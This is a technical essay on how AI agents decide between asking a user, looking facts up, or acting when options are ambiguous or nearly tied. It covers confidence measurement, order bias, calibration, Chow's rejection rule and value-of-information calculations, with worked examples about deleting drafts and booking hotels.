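If the shared-action test shows that important information is missing, the agent has to decide where to look for it. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passenger who wants a later flight. Only the passenger can say what "later" means, but the agent can look up the ticket number and the available seats. The agent wastes the passenger's time if it asks for the ticket number, and may book the wrong flight if it doesn't ask what "later" means.

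Their system, PROUR, estimates the two kinds of doubt separately. At each step, a model proposes five interpretations of what the user wants and suggests up to four next actions for each. It then works out how likely every suggested action would be under each interpretation. Let pₖ be the probabilities under interpretation k, and p̄ their average. The spread of a set of probabilities is its entropy, H, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The total doubt splits into two parts:

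H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ)] + average of H(pₖ).

The part in square brackets measures how much the choice of action depends on the interpretation. If it is above 0.25, the agent asks the user. The last term measures the doubt that remains once the interpretation is fixed. If only this term is high (above 0.20), the agent uses read-only tools to gather more information. Otherwise it acts.

For the drafts, one interpretation picks out the file with "old" in its name and the other picks out the file with the older date. Each has zero entropy, but their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). All of that entropy comes from disagreement between the interpretations, so the agent asks the manager which one was meant. If the manager had said "delete the draft the client rejected", there would be only one interpretation. An agent that didn't know which draft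 the client had rejected would still have an entropy of 0.69, but all of it would lie within that interpretation, so the agent would check the correspondence.

In the hotel example, the request has one interpretation and the agent is evenly split between the two rooms, so the numbers are the same as for the rejected draft. PROUR would therefore send the agent to look for a fact that distinguishes two rooms the manager likes equally. Like the margin, entropy does not show whether an even split matters, so the shared-action test should come first.

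Li and colleagues tested PROUR on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the agent, PROUR completed 28.2% of tasks, compared with 17.4% for the agent alone and 23.6% for the best earlier method. It took 21 steps, compared with 29 for the agent alone. With a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PROUR raised the success rate from 37.1% to 48.2%.

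The benefit of choosing between asking the user and checking the world is less certain. A version of PROUR that could only ask completed 25.2% of tasks, and one that could only check completed 22.9%. The full version's three-point lead over asking alone could be due to chance, since the test covered 165 tasks with three runs each. The evidence that the calculation identifies the source of doubt is stronger. On 240 airline decisions, it scored 74% on a measure that gives equal weight to acting, asking and checking, while a model prompted to choose directly scored 54%. But the calculation needs about 30 model calls per decision and new thresholds for each model.

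The study also suggests that agents should usually try to look something up before asking the user. Of 19,022 moments of uncertainty in τ-bench, 89% were about the world and 11% were about the user. In 645 of these moments, the agent had asked the user something it could have looked up. GPT-5.5 labelled the moments and the researchers corrected its labels. The proportions probably depend on the setting, because a customer service system holds detailed records, while someone who asks for a new website may have written down very little.

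PROUR nevertheless resolves doubt about the user first, because what the agent needs to look up may depend on what the user wants. This order is sensible for the flight, where searching for seats is pointless until the passenger has explained what "later" means. It is less sensible for the drafts, because if the manager emailed a colleague last week about which draft was still in use, the agent can read that email instead of interrupting the manager.

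### Options that do not trade off

Sometimes the agent has all the facts and the person still has no preference. The standard philosophical example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even a perfect forecast of both outcomes might not have told him which was better.

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this relation parity. Two options are on a par if they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the broader term "incommensurable" for two options when neither is better and they are not equal.

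The usual way to tell such options from equal ones is the small-improvement test. Suppose a person prefers neither A nor B, and A+ is a slightly better version of A. If A and B were exactly equal, A+ would have to be better than B. If the person still has no preference between A+ and B, then A and B were not equal. A £5 discount on the third-floor room would settle the choice between the two rooms, but the same discount on the country house would probably not settle the choice between the house and the station hotel.

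Ignorance can produce the same result. Someone who has no idea which draft is still in use won't pick one to delete just because that would free slightly more disk space. The agent therefore has to rule out missing information before the test can show that the options do not trade off. A minority of philosophers hold that hard choices are always a matter of ignorance. If they are right, the test never shows anything more than ignorance.

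Wang argues that AI agents built to optimise several objectives cannot recognise these choices. The most common method adds up weighted scores for each objective, which always makes one option better or the two exactly equal. The main alternative, Pareto optimisation, keeps every option that no other option matches or beats on all objectives, which leaves too many. For example, it would keep both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because the cake is better on the single objective of cake.

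Suppose, for example, that the country house scores 8 for quiet and 4 for ease of travel, and the station hotel scores 4 and 8. With equal weights, both score 6. Raising the house's quiet score to 8.2 gives it a total of 6.1 and makes it the winner, so the weighted sum has treated the options as equal. Pareto optimisation correctly keeps both venues before and after the improvement. But it also keeps a remote lodge that scores 8.1 for quiet and 1 for travel, although hardly anyone would choose it over the original house.

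The problem is easier to fix than Wang's stronger statements suggest, and Wang proposes the fix. The agent can use several reasonable sets of weights and prefer one option to another only if it scores higher under every set. As the weight on quiet rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the house's score rises from 5.6 to 6.4 and the hotel's falls from 6.4 to 5.6, so the agent prefers neither, even after the house's quiet score improves to 8.2. It does prefer the house to the lodge, which scores lower under every set. Standard weighted sums can therefore represent a hard choice if the agent uses more than one.

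If the third-floor room is very slightly quieter and the fourth-floor room has a very slightly better view, different weights will favour different rooms, and this method will lead the agent to treat a trivial choice as a hard one. The agent should therefore also check how much the scores differ. The designer has to decide which weights are reasonable, and a wider range will lead the agent to classify more choices as hard.

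The calculation is also a form of the shared-action test, with each set of weights as a possible objective. An empty intersection may mean that the manager has a preference the agent does not know, or has none. The agent cannot tell which from the scores, but one message can serve both cases: "The country house is quieter, but the station hotel is easier for everyone to reach. Which matters more for this meeting?" A manager who has a preference can answer at once, and one who has none can see what to weigh. When little is at stake, the agent can just pick. Wang accepts an arbitrary choice between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, but not in the case of Sartre's student.

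Wang concedes that the argument may not apply directly to language models, which do not explicitly score options against objectives. They can describe a choice as hard but do not always treat it that way. Hosseini and colleagues asked four models to compare bundles of items when neither bundle was better item by item. All four nearly always favoured the bundle with the single best item, even when it had one item and the other had 20, and they seldom described this as an assumption.

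### Why people decline to choose

When an agent asks and the person replies "you decide", the person may not think the options are equally good. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether indecision means that the options seem equally good by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each participant answered 15 questions. One group of 60 had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin.

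The second group chose the coin 275 times out of 930. If they had done so only when the patients seemed equal, counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient should have reproduced the first group's results. That method gave the more popular patients 77% of the votes, but the first group, which had to choose, gave them 83%. Ignoring the coin flips gave 89%, which was too high. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who chose the coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time if forced, so many of them leaned one way and still declined to choose. The statistical test seems to treat all of a person's answers as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of this result.

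McElfresh and colleagues turn several explanations into formulas. In these, u(i) is how good option i is for the person, and λ is a threshold. The person scores three responses (choosing i, choosing j and declining) and tends to give the one with the highest score.

| Reason for declining | Score for choosing i over j | Score for declining |
|---|---|---|
| The options are too close | u(i) − u(j) | λ |
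| Neither is good enough | u(i) | λ |
| Both are very good | u(i) | 2 × the lower of u(i) and u(j), − λ |
| Each is better in some way | i's smallest advantage on any feature | λ |

A fifth model, in which people decline because the options are too far apart, is there mainly for completeness. In every model, random noise makes the person's response probabilistic, with the chance of each response proportional to e raised to its score.

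Suppose the manager values two hotels at 3 and 1 but needs at least 4 to be happy. The second model predicts that the manager will probably decline both, even though one is clearly better. The agent should then look for more hotels or suggest a higher budget rather than toss a coin. If the manager declines because each hotel is better than the other in some way, the agent should explain the trade-off. It is safe to pick either hotel only when the first reason applies, and perhaps the third.

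McElfresh and colleagues cite Chang and use "parity" to mean closeness, but Chang means something different by it. A small improvement to one option can settle a choice between two close options, but not between two that are on a par.

People may also decline to choose because they do not want to be responsible for the outcome. Psychologists have found this to be common in moral decisions. A manager who says "you decide" about which of two employees to lay off may have a clear preference but not want to be responsible for the choice. In that case, an agent that took the reply as indifference and picked a name at random would have badly misread it.

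## Measuring confidence between two options

When no single action suits every reading of a request, an agent needs an estimate of how strongly its evidence favours one option over the other. A designer can get this estimate from a language model in four ways: read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, ask it for a probability for each option, have it score each option separately, or have it choose many times and count how often it picks each one. None of these methods is reliable in a near-tie without further checks.

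### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it knows. If the office agent lists the two drafts as A and B and has the model answer with a single letter, the probability of A relative to B is

P(A) = exp(u_A/τ) / [exp(u_A/τ) + exp(u_B/τ)],

where u_A and u_B are the logits and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Only the gap between the logits matters. At a temperature of 1, a gap of zero gives 50–50, a gap of 0.85 gives 70–30, and a gap of 3.5 gives 97–3.

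Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, because the model calculates them anyway, but not every provider reveals them. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, could read them for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. They studied a puzzle in which a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which of 24 pieces to place. The AI sees the pieces, many of which look alike, but not the target. GPT-4.1 gave its chosen piece an average token probability of 0.97, but only 53% of its 554 placements were correct.

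A simpler test is to offer a model the same thing twice. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models pairs of identical investment portfolios labelled A and B. A model with no preference should split its probability evenly. Llama 3.1 (8B) came closest, with an average split of about 58–42. Nine of the twelve, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, put more than 95% on one of the two labels on average. An agent that relied on these probabilities would measure a margin of over 90 points between identical options. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and newer ones may do better.

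### Stated probabilities

The designer can instead ask the model to give each option a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. This takes one short extra call and works with any provider. Poelitz and colleagues asked for these probabilities in a separate call from the one that chose the piece, and compared them with the token probabilities for the same placements.

| Signal | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
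|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Token probability, rescaled | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Stated belief | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of placements with similar confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct placement has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the placement was correct and 0 if it was wrong.

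For the rescaled version, the researchers divided the scores by 16.5, a constant they fitted to other placements with known outcomes. With only two options, this would turn a 97–3 split into about 55–45. The rescaling mostly fixed the overconfidence, but it did not make the signal any better at separating correct placements from wrong ones.

Stated beliefs were much better calibrated than the raw token probabilities, but they provided little information about individual placements. Predicting 53.4% every time, regardless of the puzzle, would have given no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.249, slightly better than the 0.253 for stated beliefs. The differences in AUROC between the three signals could be due to chance.

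*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Several models did worse than calibrated random guessing, though two beat the human tester.

Stated confidence can still be informative on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. It gave each a probability and attempted 87 of them. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.71, which is fairly good given that the model had already left out the problems it thought it was unlikely to resolve.

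### Similar options barely raise stated doubt

Poelitz and colleagues also tested what raises a model's stated doubt. They replayed turns from the puzzle with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, first making the instruction vaguer in steps, from a piece's number and full description down to "Place the next piece." Accuracy fell, and the models spread their stated beliefs over more pieces and more often held off placing anything.

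The researchers then kept the instruction the same and changed the other pieces, from a board where nothing resembled the target to one with five look-alikes. Errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the spread of the models' stated beliefs grew only about a fifth as much per step as it had when the instructions became vaguer. With images, none of the models became significantly more likely to hold off.

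The models' beliefs moved to a different piece instead of spreading out. With images, the piece with the highest probability changed on 38% of turns when the look-alikes were present, and 79% of those changes landed on a look-alike. The highest probability fell by only about 7 points when the top piece changed, and by 6 points when it stayed the same. The models were therefore almost as confident in the wrong look-alike as they had been in the right piece.

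Some of the errors in the puzzle were probably visual, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers described the pieces in words. A vague instruction such as "the old draft" may raise the agent's stated doubt, while the resemblance between "Proposal draft (old)" and "Proposal draft" may not. This is a serious problem for near-ties, which often involve similar options. A designer should not rely on the model to notice look-alikes. Ordinary code can count the files whose names match the instruction and, if there is more than one, make the model compare them directly.

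The models rarely asked which piece the person meant. With images, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Nearly all the questions named the confusing piece, so the models could ask well when they did ask. GPT-5 asked on 22% of turns where the AI in the original session had placed the wrong piece and 11% of turns where it had placed the right one. GPT-5.5 asked on around 3% of turns in both cases.

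A fixed rule based on stated doubt would not have done much better. If the models had flagged every placement for which their beliefs were more spread out than usual, they would have caught 57–68% of the wrong placements but also flagged 41–48% of the correct ones. In a separate experiment, people who saw warnings based on this signal used them poorly.

### Separate scores

An agent can also score each option without seeing the other. The office agent might use two calls, one per file, to rate from 1 to 10 how well each file fits the description "the old draft". If both files get an 8, the agent at least has evidence that they fit about equally well.

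In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. Each model compared the answers in each pair directly 50 times and scored each answer separately 50 times. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yet on a typical task, the model gave the same verdict in about 95% of its direct comparisons.

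Yagubyan's conclusion that forcing a choice can create winners where there is no real difference in quality may be true, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Both sets of answers averaged above 9, which left little room on the scale for a real difference to show. The statistical test checked whether one set was better across all the tasks, so it could show no difference even if each set clearly won half of them. Both judges are also small, older models from one company. A safer conclusion is that an agent can't tell much about the size of the gap from a consistent winner alone and needs the scores as well.

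A single score is too noisy for this purpose. When the same model rescored the same answer, the score typically varied by about 0.6 points. The margin of error is therefore about 1.2 points for one score and, if the errors are independent, about 1.7 points for the difference between two. If one draft gets an 8 and the other a 9, the agent has almost no evidence about which is better.

Scoring options separately removes the effect of which option comes first, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the scores depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores. Averaging over about three random orders gave most of the achievable improvement. More reasoning did not consistently help in the model tested.

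### Counting choices with the order swapped

The fourth method is to ask the model to choose many times and count the results. It needs no special access, but each repetition costs another call. For the two drafts, the procedure is:

1. Write the question with the instruction, both files and the evidence about each, listing "Proposal draft (old)" first.
2. Write a second version that differs only in listing "Proposal draft" first.
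3. Run each version ten times, in a fresh conversation each time so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.
4. Count how often the model picks "Proposal draft (old)" in each version.
5. Add the two counts and compare the total with what a fair coin would give.

Suppose the agent picks "Proposal draft (old)" 14 times out of 20. If it had no preference, its picks would behave like 20 tosses of a fair coin. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, 60,460 (5.8%) contain 14 or more heads. A split at least this uneven in either direction is twice as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.12. By the usual 5% standard, this is not enough evidence that the agent prefers either file. With 15 picks out of 20, the p-value would be about 0.04.

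If the model picks the same file in 14 of 20 calls, the p-value of 0.12 does not prove either a preference or a tie. The model's long-run rate of picking that file could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The agent should treat the choice as a near-tie for now. More calls would narrow the range, though detecting a small lean takes a great many.

The separate counts show whether the order influenced the result.

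| "Proposal draft (old)" listed first | Listed second | Total | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 14 of 20 | A lean towards this file, with no sign of an order effect |
| 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 14 of 20 | A lean towards this file and a pull towards whichever is first |
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 20 | Only a pull towards whichever is first |

In the last row, an agent that never swapped the order would get the same answer all ten times and conclude that it was certain. More calls in the same order would not reveal the mistake, because a preference for the file and a preference for whichever option comes first produce the same picks. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot separate quality from a preference for how an option is presented. Swapping the order corrects only for order, so the model may still favour a draft because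 the prompt describes it at greater length. In tests of fifteen models, this bias towards longer text was strong in cheap models and absent in the leading ones.

The temperature also affects the count. In a one-word answer, a logit gap of 0.85 produces about 14 picks out of 20 at a temperature of 1 and about 17 at a temperature of 0.5, with a p-value of 0.003 for the latter. The evidence about the drafts is the same, so a designer should fix the temperature before interpreting any counts. At a temperature of zero, repeated calls mostly return the same answer, so ten calls provide little more evidence than one. When Yagubyan lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the share of comparisons that differed from the majority verdict fell from 13% to 3% for GPT-4o-mini and from 14% to 8% for GPT-4.1-mini.

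Letting the model answer "tie" also helps. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), models with that option chose it every time they compared two identical plain texts, in either order. When only one of the texts displayed citations, the order affected their answers again.

A graded answer gives more information per call. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a scale from +2 (the first option is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If m₁ is the answer when a given option comes first and m₂ is the answer when it comes second, the preference for that option is (m₁ − m₂)/2 and the pull towards first place is (m₁ + m₂)/2. A model that answers +1 both times has a preference of 0 and a pull of 1. By this measure, Nemotron's answers depended mostly on a pull towards first place. DeepSeek and Qwen had a small pull towards second place, but their answers still tracked quality.

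Designers cannot assume they know which position a model favours. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that when swapping the order of two summaries changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict, the model had favoured the second position both times in 83% of cases. Yagubyan found that the same model favoured the first position, although part of that result may come from the model's preference for its own answers. The safest approach is to measure the order effect for each model and each kind of task.

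### Order matters most when the options are close

The clearest evidence on near-ties comes from an appendix to Buchanan and Foster's study. The researchers had seven open-weight models choose between portfolios described only by expected return and risk. They showed each model 180 pairs of each of three kinds, with every pair in both orders. A model that chooses by content should switch positions when the portfolios swap places, so the researchers counted how often each model picked the same position both times.

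| Kind of choice | Same position picked in both orders | Average strength of preference (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% | 6.1 |
| One has a higher return but also higher risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Equally good by the model's own estimated preferences | 42% | 1.8 |

The rate for the equally good portfolios ranged from 27% for Gemma 2 (9B) to 59% for Llama 3.1 (70B). The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that order has the most influence when two answers are close in quality.

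A model's pull towards the first option can outweigh a weak preference. Let d be the strength of the model's preference for one portfolio and b its pull towards first place, both measured as logit gaps. The gap between first and second place is b + d when the preferred portfolio comes first and b − d when it comes second. For Qwen 3 (14B), b averaged about 1.4. If d is 6, the two gaps are 7.4 and −4.6, so the model picks the portfolio it prefers both times. If d is 1, the gaps are 2.4 and 0.4, so the model favours whichever portfolio comes first, with a probability of 92% when that is the one it prefers and 60% when it is not. Half the difference between the two gaps equals d, and a d of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability of choosing the preferred portfolio without the pull towards first place.

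An order effect changes nothing when one option is clearly better, so a designer who tests an agent only on easy choices will not find it. In their main text, Buchanan and Foster write that the bias appears only when the portfolios are identical and therefore has no economic consequence. Their appendix contradicts this, because the portfolios in the second row of the table differ in both return and risk.

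When the researchers had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing, the order effect grew in all four. In Llama 3.1 (8B), it rose from 0.17 to 2.63. The models' preferences also became stronger, but by less. Larger models trained to reason may behave differently.

When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two, the odds between those two shifted in every model. Gemma 4 (31B) had the worst score, equivalent to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds, enough to turn a 50–50 split into 94–6. An agent should therefore drop clearly worse options before it measures the margin between the best two.

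### Consistent answers can be wrong

The coin test shows whether a model has a stable preference, but not whether that preference is correct. An agent that always takes "old" to refer to the file name will pick "Proposal draft (old)" 20 times out of 20, whichever option is listed first. A fair coin would produce a result that lopsided in about two of every million sets of 20 flips. But if the manager meant the date, the agent is wrong all 20 times.

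Yagubyan's two judges were each fairly consistent with themselves, but their majority verdicts differed on 7 of the 29 tasks. If those tasks had right answers, at least one judge must have been consistently wrong on some of them. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests.

To turn counts into confidence, a designer needs past choices for which people later confirmed the right answer. If options that won about 14 picks out of 20 turned out to be right 60% of the time, the agent should report 60% for such a result, not 70%. The same correction works for stated probabilities and for differences between scores. The past choices should include many near-ties, since a correction fitted to easy choices may not hold for hard ones.

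Correcting an agent's confidence scores cannot add information that the scores lack. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give an extreme example in which Llama-3.1-8B forecast its own success on simulated household tasks and tended to be more confident when it was going to fail. After correction, the calibration error fell below 0.001, but only because the forecasts had become nearly constant at the overall success rate. An agent with such forecasts would be almost perfectly calibrated but unable to tell a near-tie from an easy choice. Designers should therefore check the AUROC, which measures how well the forecasts separate successes from failures, as well as the calibration error.

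### Calibrated steps do not make a calibrated task

An agent whose confidence is calibrated at every step may still not know how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose the manager asks the agent to delete the old draft from two folders, and each folder contains the same kind of near-tie. The manager is equally likely to mean the name or the date, and means the same one in both folders. The agent's 50% confidence in each choice is calibrated.

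Multiplying the two 50% confidence figures gives a 25% chance of getting both right. But if the agent chooses by name in both folders, it gets either both right or both wrong, so the true chance is 50%. If it chooses by name in one folder and by date in the other, it always gets exactly one wrong, so the chance of getting both right is zero. The 50% confidence at each step is calibrated in all of these cases.

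Lin and colleagues use a similar example with a shared coin toss and give the general formula for two steps. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between them is ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)].

As an agent makes more choices, the chance that all of them are right depends more on how their errors are related. Ten choices made with 90% confidence each have a 35% chance of all being right if they are independent. If they all depend on the same fact, the chance is 90%. If no two errors ever occur in the same run, every run contains exactly one error and the chance is zero.

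Errors seem to cluster in the same runs. Lin and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B attempt simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, in an environment that could check every step. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of completing them without an error, but 62% of runs did so. Multiplying an agent's own confidence figures can instead overestimate success, because it compounds any overconfidence. In a separate test with chains of four questions, calibration errors grew from 0.16–0.20 on single answers to 0.36–0.53 for the whole chain.

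A designer can instead ask the agent how likely the whole task is to succeed, but this estimate can drift as the task goes on. When Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions that required looking things up, its forecasts averaged 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Averaging over all the steps hid much of this drift because the early and late errors partly cancelled out. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (72%, against 66%) but was overconfident throughout, by about 25 points early on and 61 points late. The late figure comes from only 13 forecasts.

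Designers should therefore check forecasts separately at each stage of a task and compare them with a simple baseline. On the household tasks, Lin and colleagues fitted a formula that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. It separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.76, while Qwen3.5-9B's own forecasts scored 0.53. The step count was the better predictor because failed runs tended to continue until they hit the step limit.

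## Deciding when to ask and when to act

An agent with a reliable confidence estimate still has to decide whether a question is worth the person's time. It can compare the expected loss from acting on its best guess with the burden the question would put on the person.

### Chow's rule

Let L be the cost of a wrong choice and c the cost of a question, in the same units. An agent with confidence p in its first choice expects to lose (1 − p)L by acting, as calculated earlier with the value gap in place of L. If it asks someone who reliably knows the answer, it loses only c. Asking is therefore cheaper when

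(1 − p)L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970 for classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) that may decline to sort an item and take a known penalty instead. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the penalty varies from case to case. An agent needs that version because a question disrupts a manager more during a meeting than at a quiet desk.

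Suppose the office agent is 55% confident that "Proposal draft (old)" is the file to delete, and a question takes £3 worth of the manager's time. If deletion is permanent and rewriting the lost paragraphs would cost £100, the threshold for acting is 1 − 3/100, or 97%. The expected loss from deleting the file is 0.45 × £100 = £45, compared with £3 for asking, so the agent should ask.

Now suppose the shared drive has a trash folder, and restoring a wrongly deleted file would take £4 of the manager's time. The expected loss from acting falls to 0.45 × 4 = £1.80, less than the £3 cost of asking. The threshold for acting is 1 − 3/4, or 25%, and the more likely of two options always has a probability of at least 50%, so the agent should never ask. It should move the file to the trash and report that there was a second candidate.

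The report helps keep the cost of a mistake low. A mistake costs £4 only if the manager notices it before the drive empties the trash. If the manager overlooks it, which happens with probability u, it costs £100, so the average cost of a mistake is 4 + 96u pounds. At 55% confidence, the agent should ask instead of acting if u is above about 3%.

Designers can often remove the need for a question by making the action reversible. An agent can move a file instead of deleting it, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it.

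The agent does not need a precise confidence figure to decide whether to ask. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if c/L is 0.2, the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%, because both are above the threshold of 80%. An agent that cannot tell 55% from 75% will still ask before a permanent deletion. Rough cost estimates are also enough. At 55% confidence and £3 a question, the agent should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than £6.67, so it should ask whether the lost paragraphs are worth £50 or £500.

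### When the person or the agent is wrong

If the manager answers correctly only 90% of the time and the agent follows the answer, the expected cost of asking is c plus a tenth of L. Before a permanent deletion, that is £3 + £10 = £13, still far less than the £45 expected cost of acting. The confidence above which the agent should act without asking drops from 97% to 87%. With the trash folder, asking costs £3.40 and acting costs £1.80, so the agent should still act.

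As in the off-switch game, this manager cannot help an agent that is more than 90% confident in its first choice. The agent should keep that choice whatever the manager answers, and *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* notes that information has value only if it changes the decision.

People also leave out relevant facts. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave 19 people facts that a planning agent needed but could not look up, such as the time by which a vehicle had to be back at the depot. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it. A language model in the same role omitted it in only 7% of replies. Most tests in this field use simulated users, so they may overstate how much an agent learns from each exchange.

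An overconfident agent can do more damage than a fallible manager. Suppose it reports 98% confidence in choices of this kind but gets only 55% of them right. Since 98% is above the threshold of 97%, it deletes the file. It calculates an expected loss of £2, but the true expected loss is £45, which is £42 more than a reliable answer would have cost. With the trash folder, the same overconfidence does no harm, because the agent should act whether its chance of being right is 98% or 55%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

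It is also hard to check whether an agent's confidence is accurate at very high thresholds. Over 100 past choices made at 98% confidence, a calibrated agent makes two mistakes on average. An agent that is right only 95% of the time makes five on average, but it has about a 12% chance of making two or fewer and looking calibrated. When a mistake would be serious enough to put the threshold above about 95%, it is safer to use ordinary code that forces a question whenever two files match the instruction than to rely on the agent's confidence.

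### Options that differ by degrees

Chow's rule treats every mistake as equally bad, but one hotel may be slightly better than another or much better, and the agent may not know which. Let D be how much more, in pounds, the agent's first choice is worth to the manager than its second. Suppose the agent's beliefs about D follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. The mean is zero or more because the agent's first choice is the option it expects to be better.

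If the agent books its first choice now, it gains m on average compared with booking the second. If it could learn D beforehand, it would book the first hotel when D was positive and the second when D was negative, for an average gain of E[max(D, 0)]. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, give a formula for this average, which works out as mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s). Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. Subtracting m leaves the value of perfect information:

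V = sφ(m/s) − mΦ(−m/s).

At an exact tie, m is zero and V is 0.40s. *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) explains that all of this value comes from cases where the second option is actually better. In the other cases, the agent would have chosen correctly without asking.

Suppose a question costs £5. One of two hotels is quiet and the other is near the client, and the agent does not know which matters more to the manager, so s is £50. At a tie, perfect information is worth £20, and the agent should ask. For the two rooms on different floors, s is perhaps £5, so perfect information is worth £2, and the agent should book one without asking. In both cases, its confidence is 50% and its margin is zero.

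| Confidence in the first choice | m/s | Value of perfect information if s = £50 | Value if s = £5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | £20 | £2.00 |
| 69% | 0.5 | £10 | £1.00 |
| 84% | 1 | £4 | £0.40 |

Asking about the hotels is most useful when they are tied, and becomes less useful as the first choice pulls ahead. A tie between the rooms also leaves the agent as unsure as it can be, but doubt should not trigger a question there, because even a perfect answer would not justify the interruption. If a question costs £5, a tie becomes worth resolving when the spread reaches £12.50.

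The value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of a real answer, which may be vague or wrong. The formula is therefore a useful first check. If even perfect information would not justify asking a question, the agent need not consider what to ask.

The formula also assumes that D follows a bell curve. For three treatments in a clinical trial, Lee and colleagues' extended version gave a value of $1,019 for perfect information, close to the $976 they got by resampling the patients' data. The assumption fits the two drafts less well, because D is either +£100 or −£100. At even odds, the formula gives £40, while the true value is £50.

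An agent can estimate the value of asking without the curve by listing what the manager might want. Suppose there is a 50% chance that quiet matters, making the first hotel £60 better, a 40% chance that distance matters, making the second £50 better, and a 10% chance that the manager doesn't care. The first hotel is better by £10 on average. But booking it would lose £50 in the 40% of cases where distance matters, so knowing for certain what the manager wants is worth £20.

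### Putting a value on a real question

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model does this calculation for each question it might ask. The model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, generates possible answers to the question, and re-estimates the probabilities after each answer. The agent asks the question that most improves its expected result, if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

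Dong and colleagues compared this method with simpler rules in a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with medical diagnoses, worth 10 each. Every question asked subtracted a penalty from the score. For each penalty size, they tried nine settings for the simpler rules and kept the best. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Price per question | Best simpler rule | Its score | Score of the value calculation |
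|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The best confidence threshold fell from 90% to 50% as the penalty for each question rose, so a threshold tuned for one penalty would have done badly at another. The value calculation needed no tuning and performed best at the three lower penalties, but not at the two highest. At a penalty of 0.20, it did worse than an agent that never asked, so it must have overestimated how much its questions would help. Poor calibration is a likely cause, since Dong and colleagues found the models less well calibrated on diagnoses than on animals.

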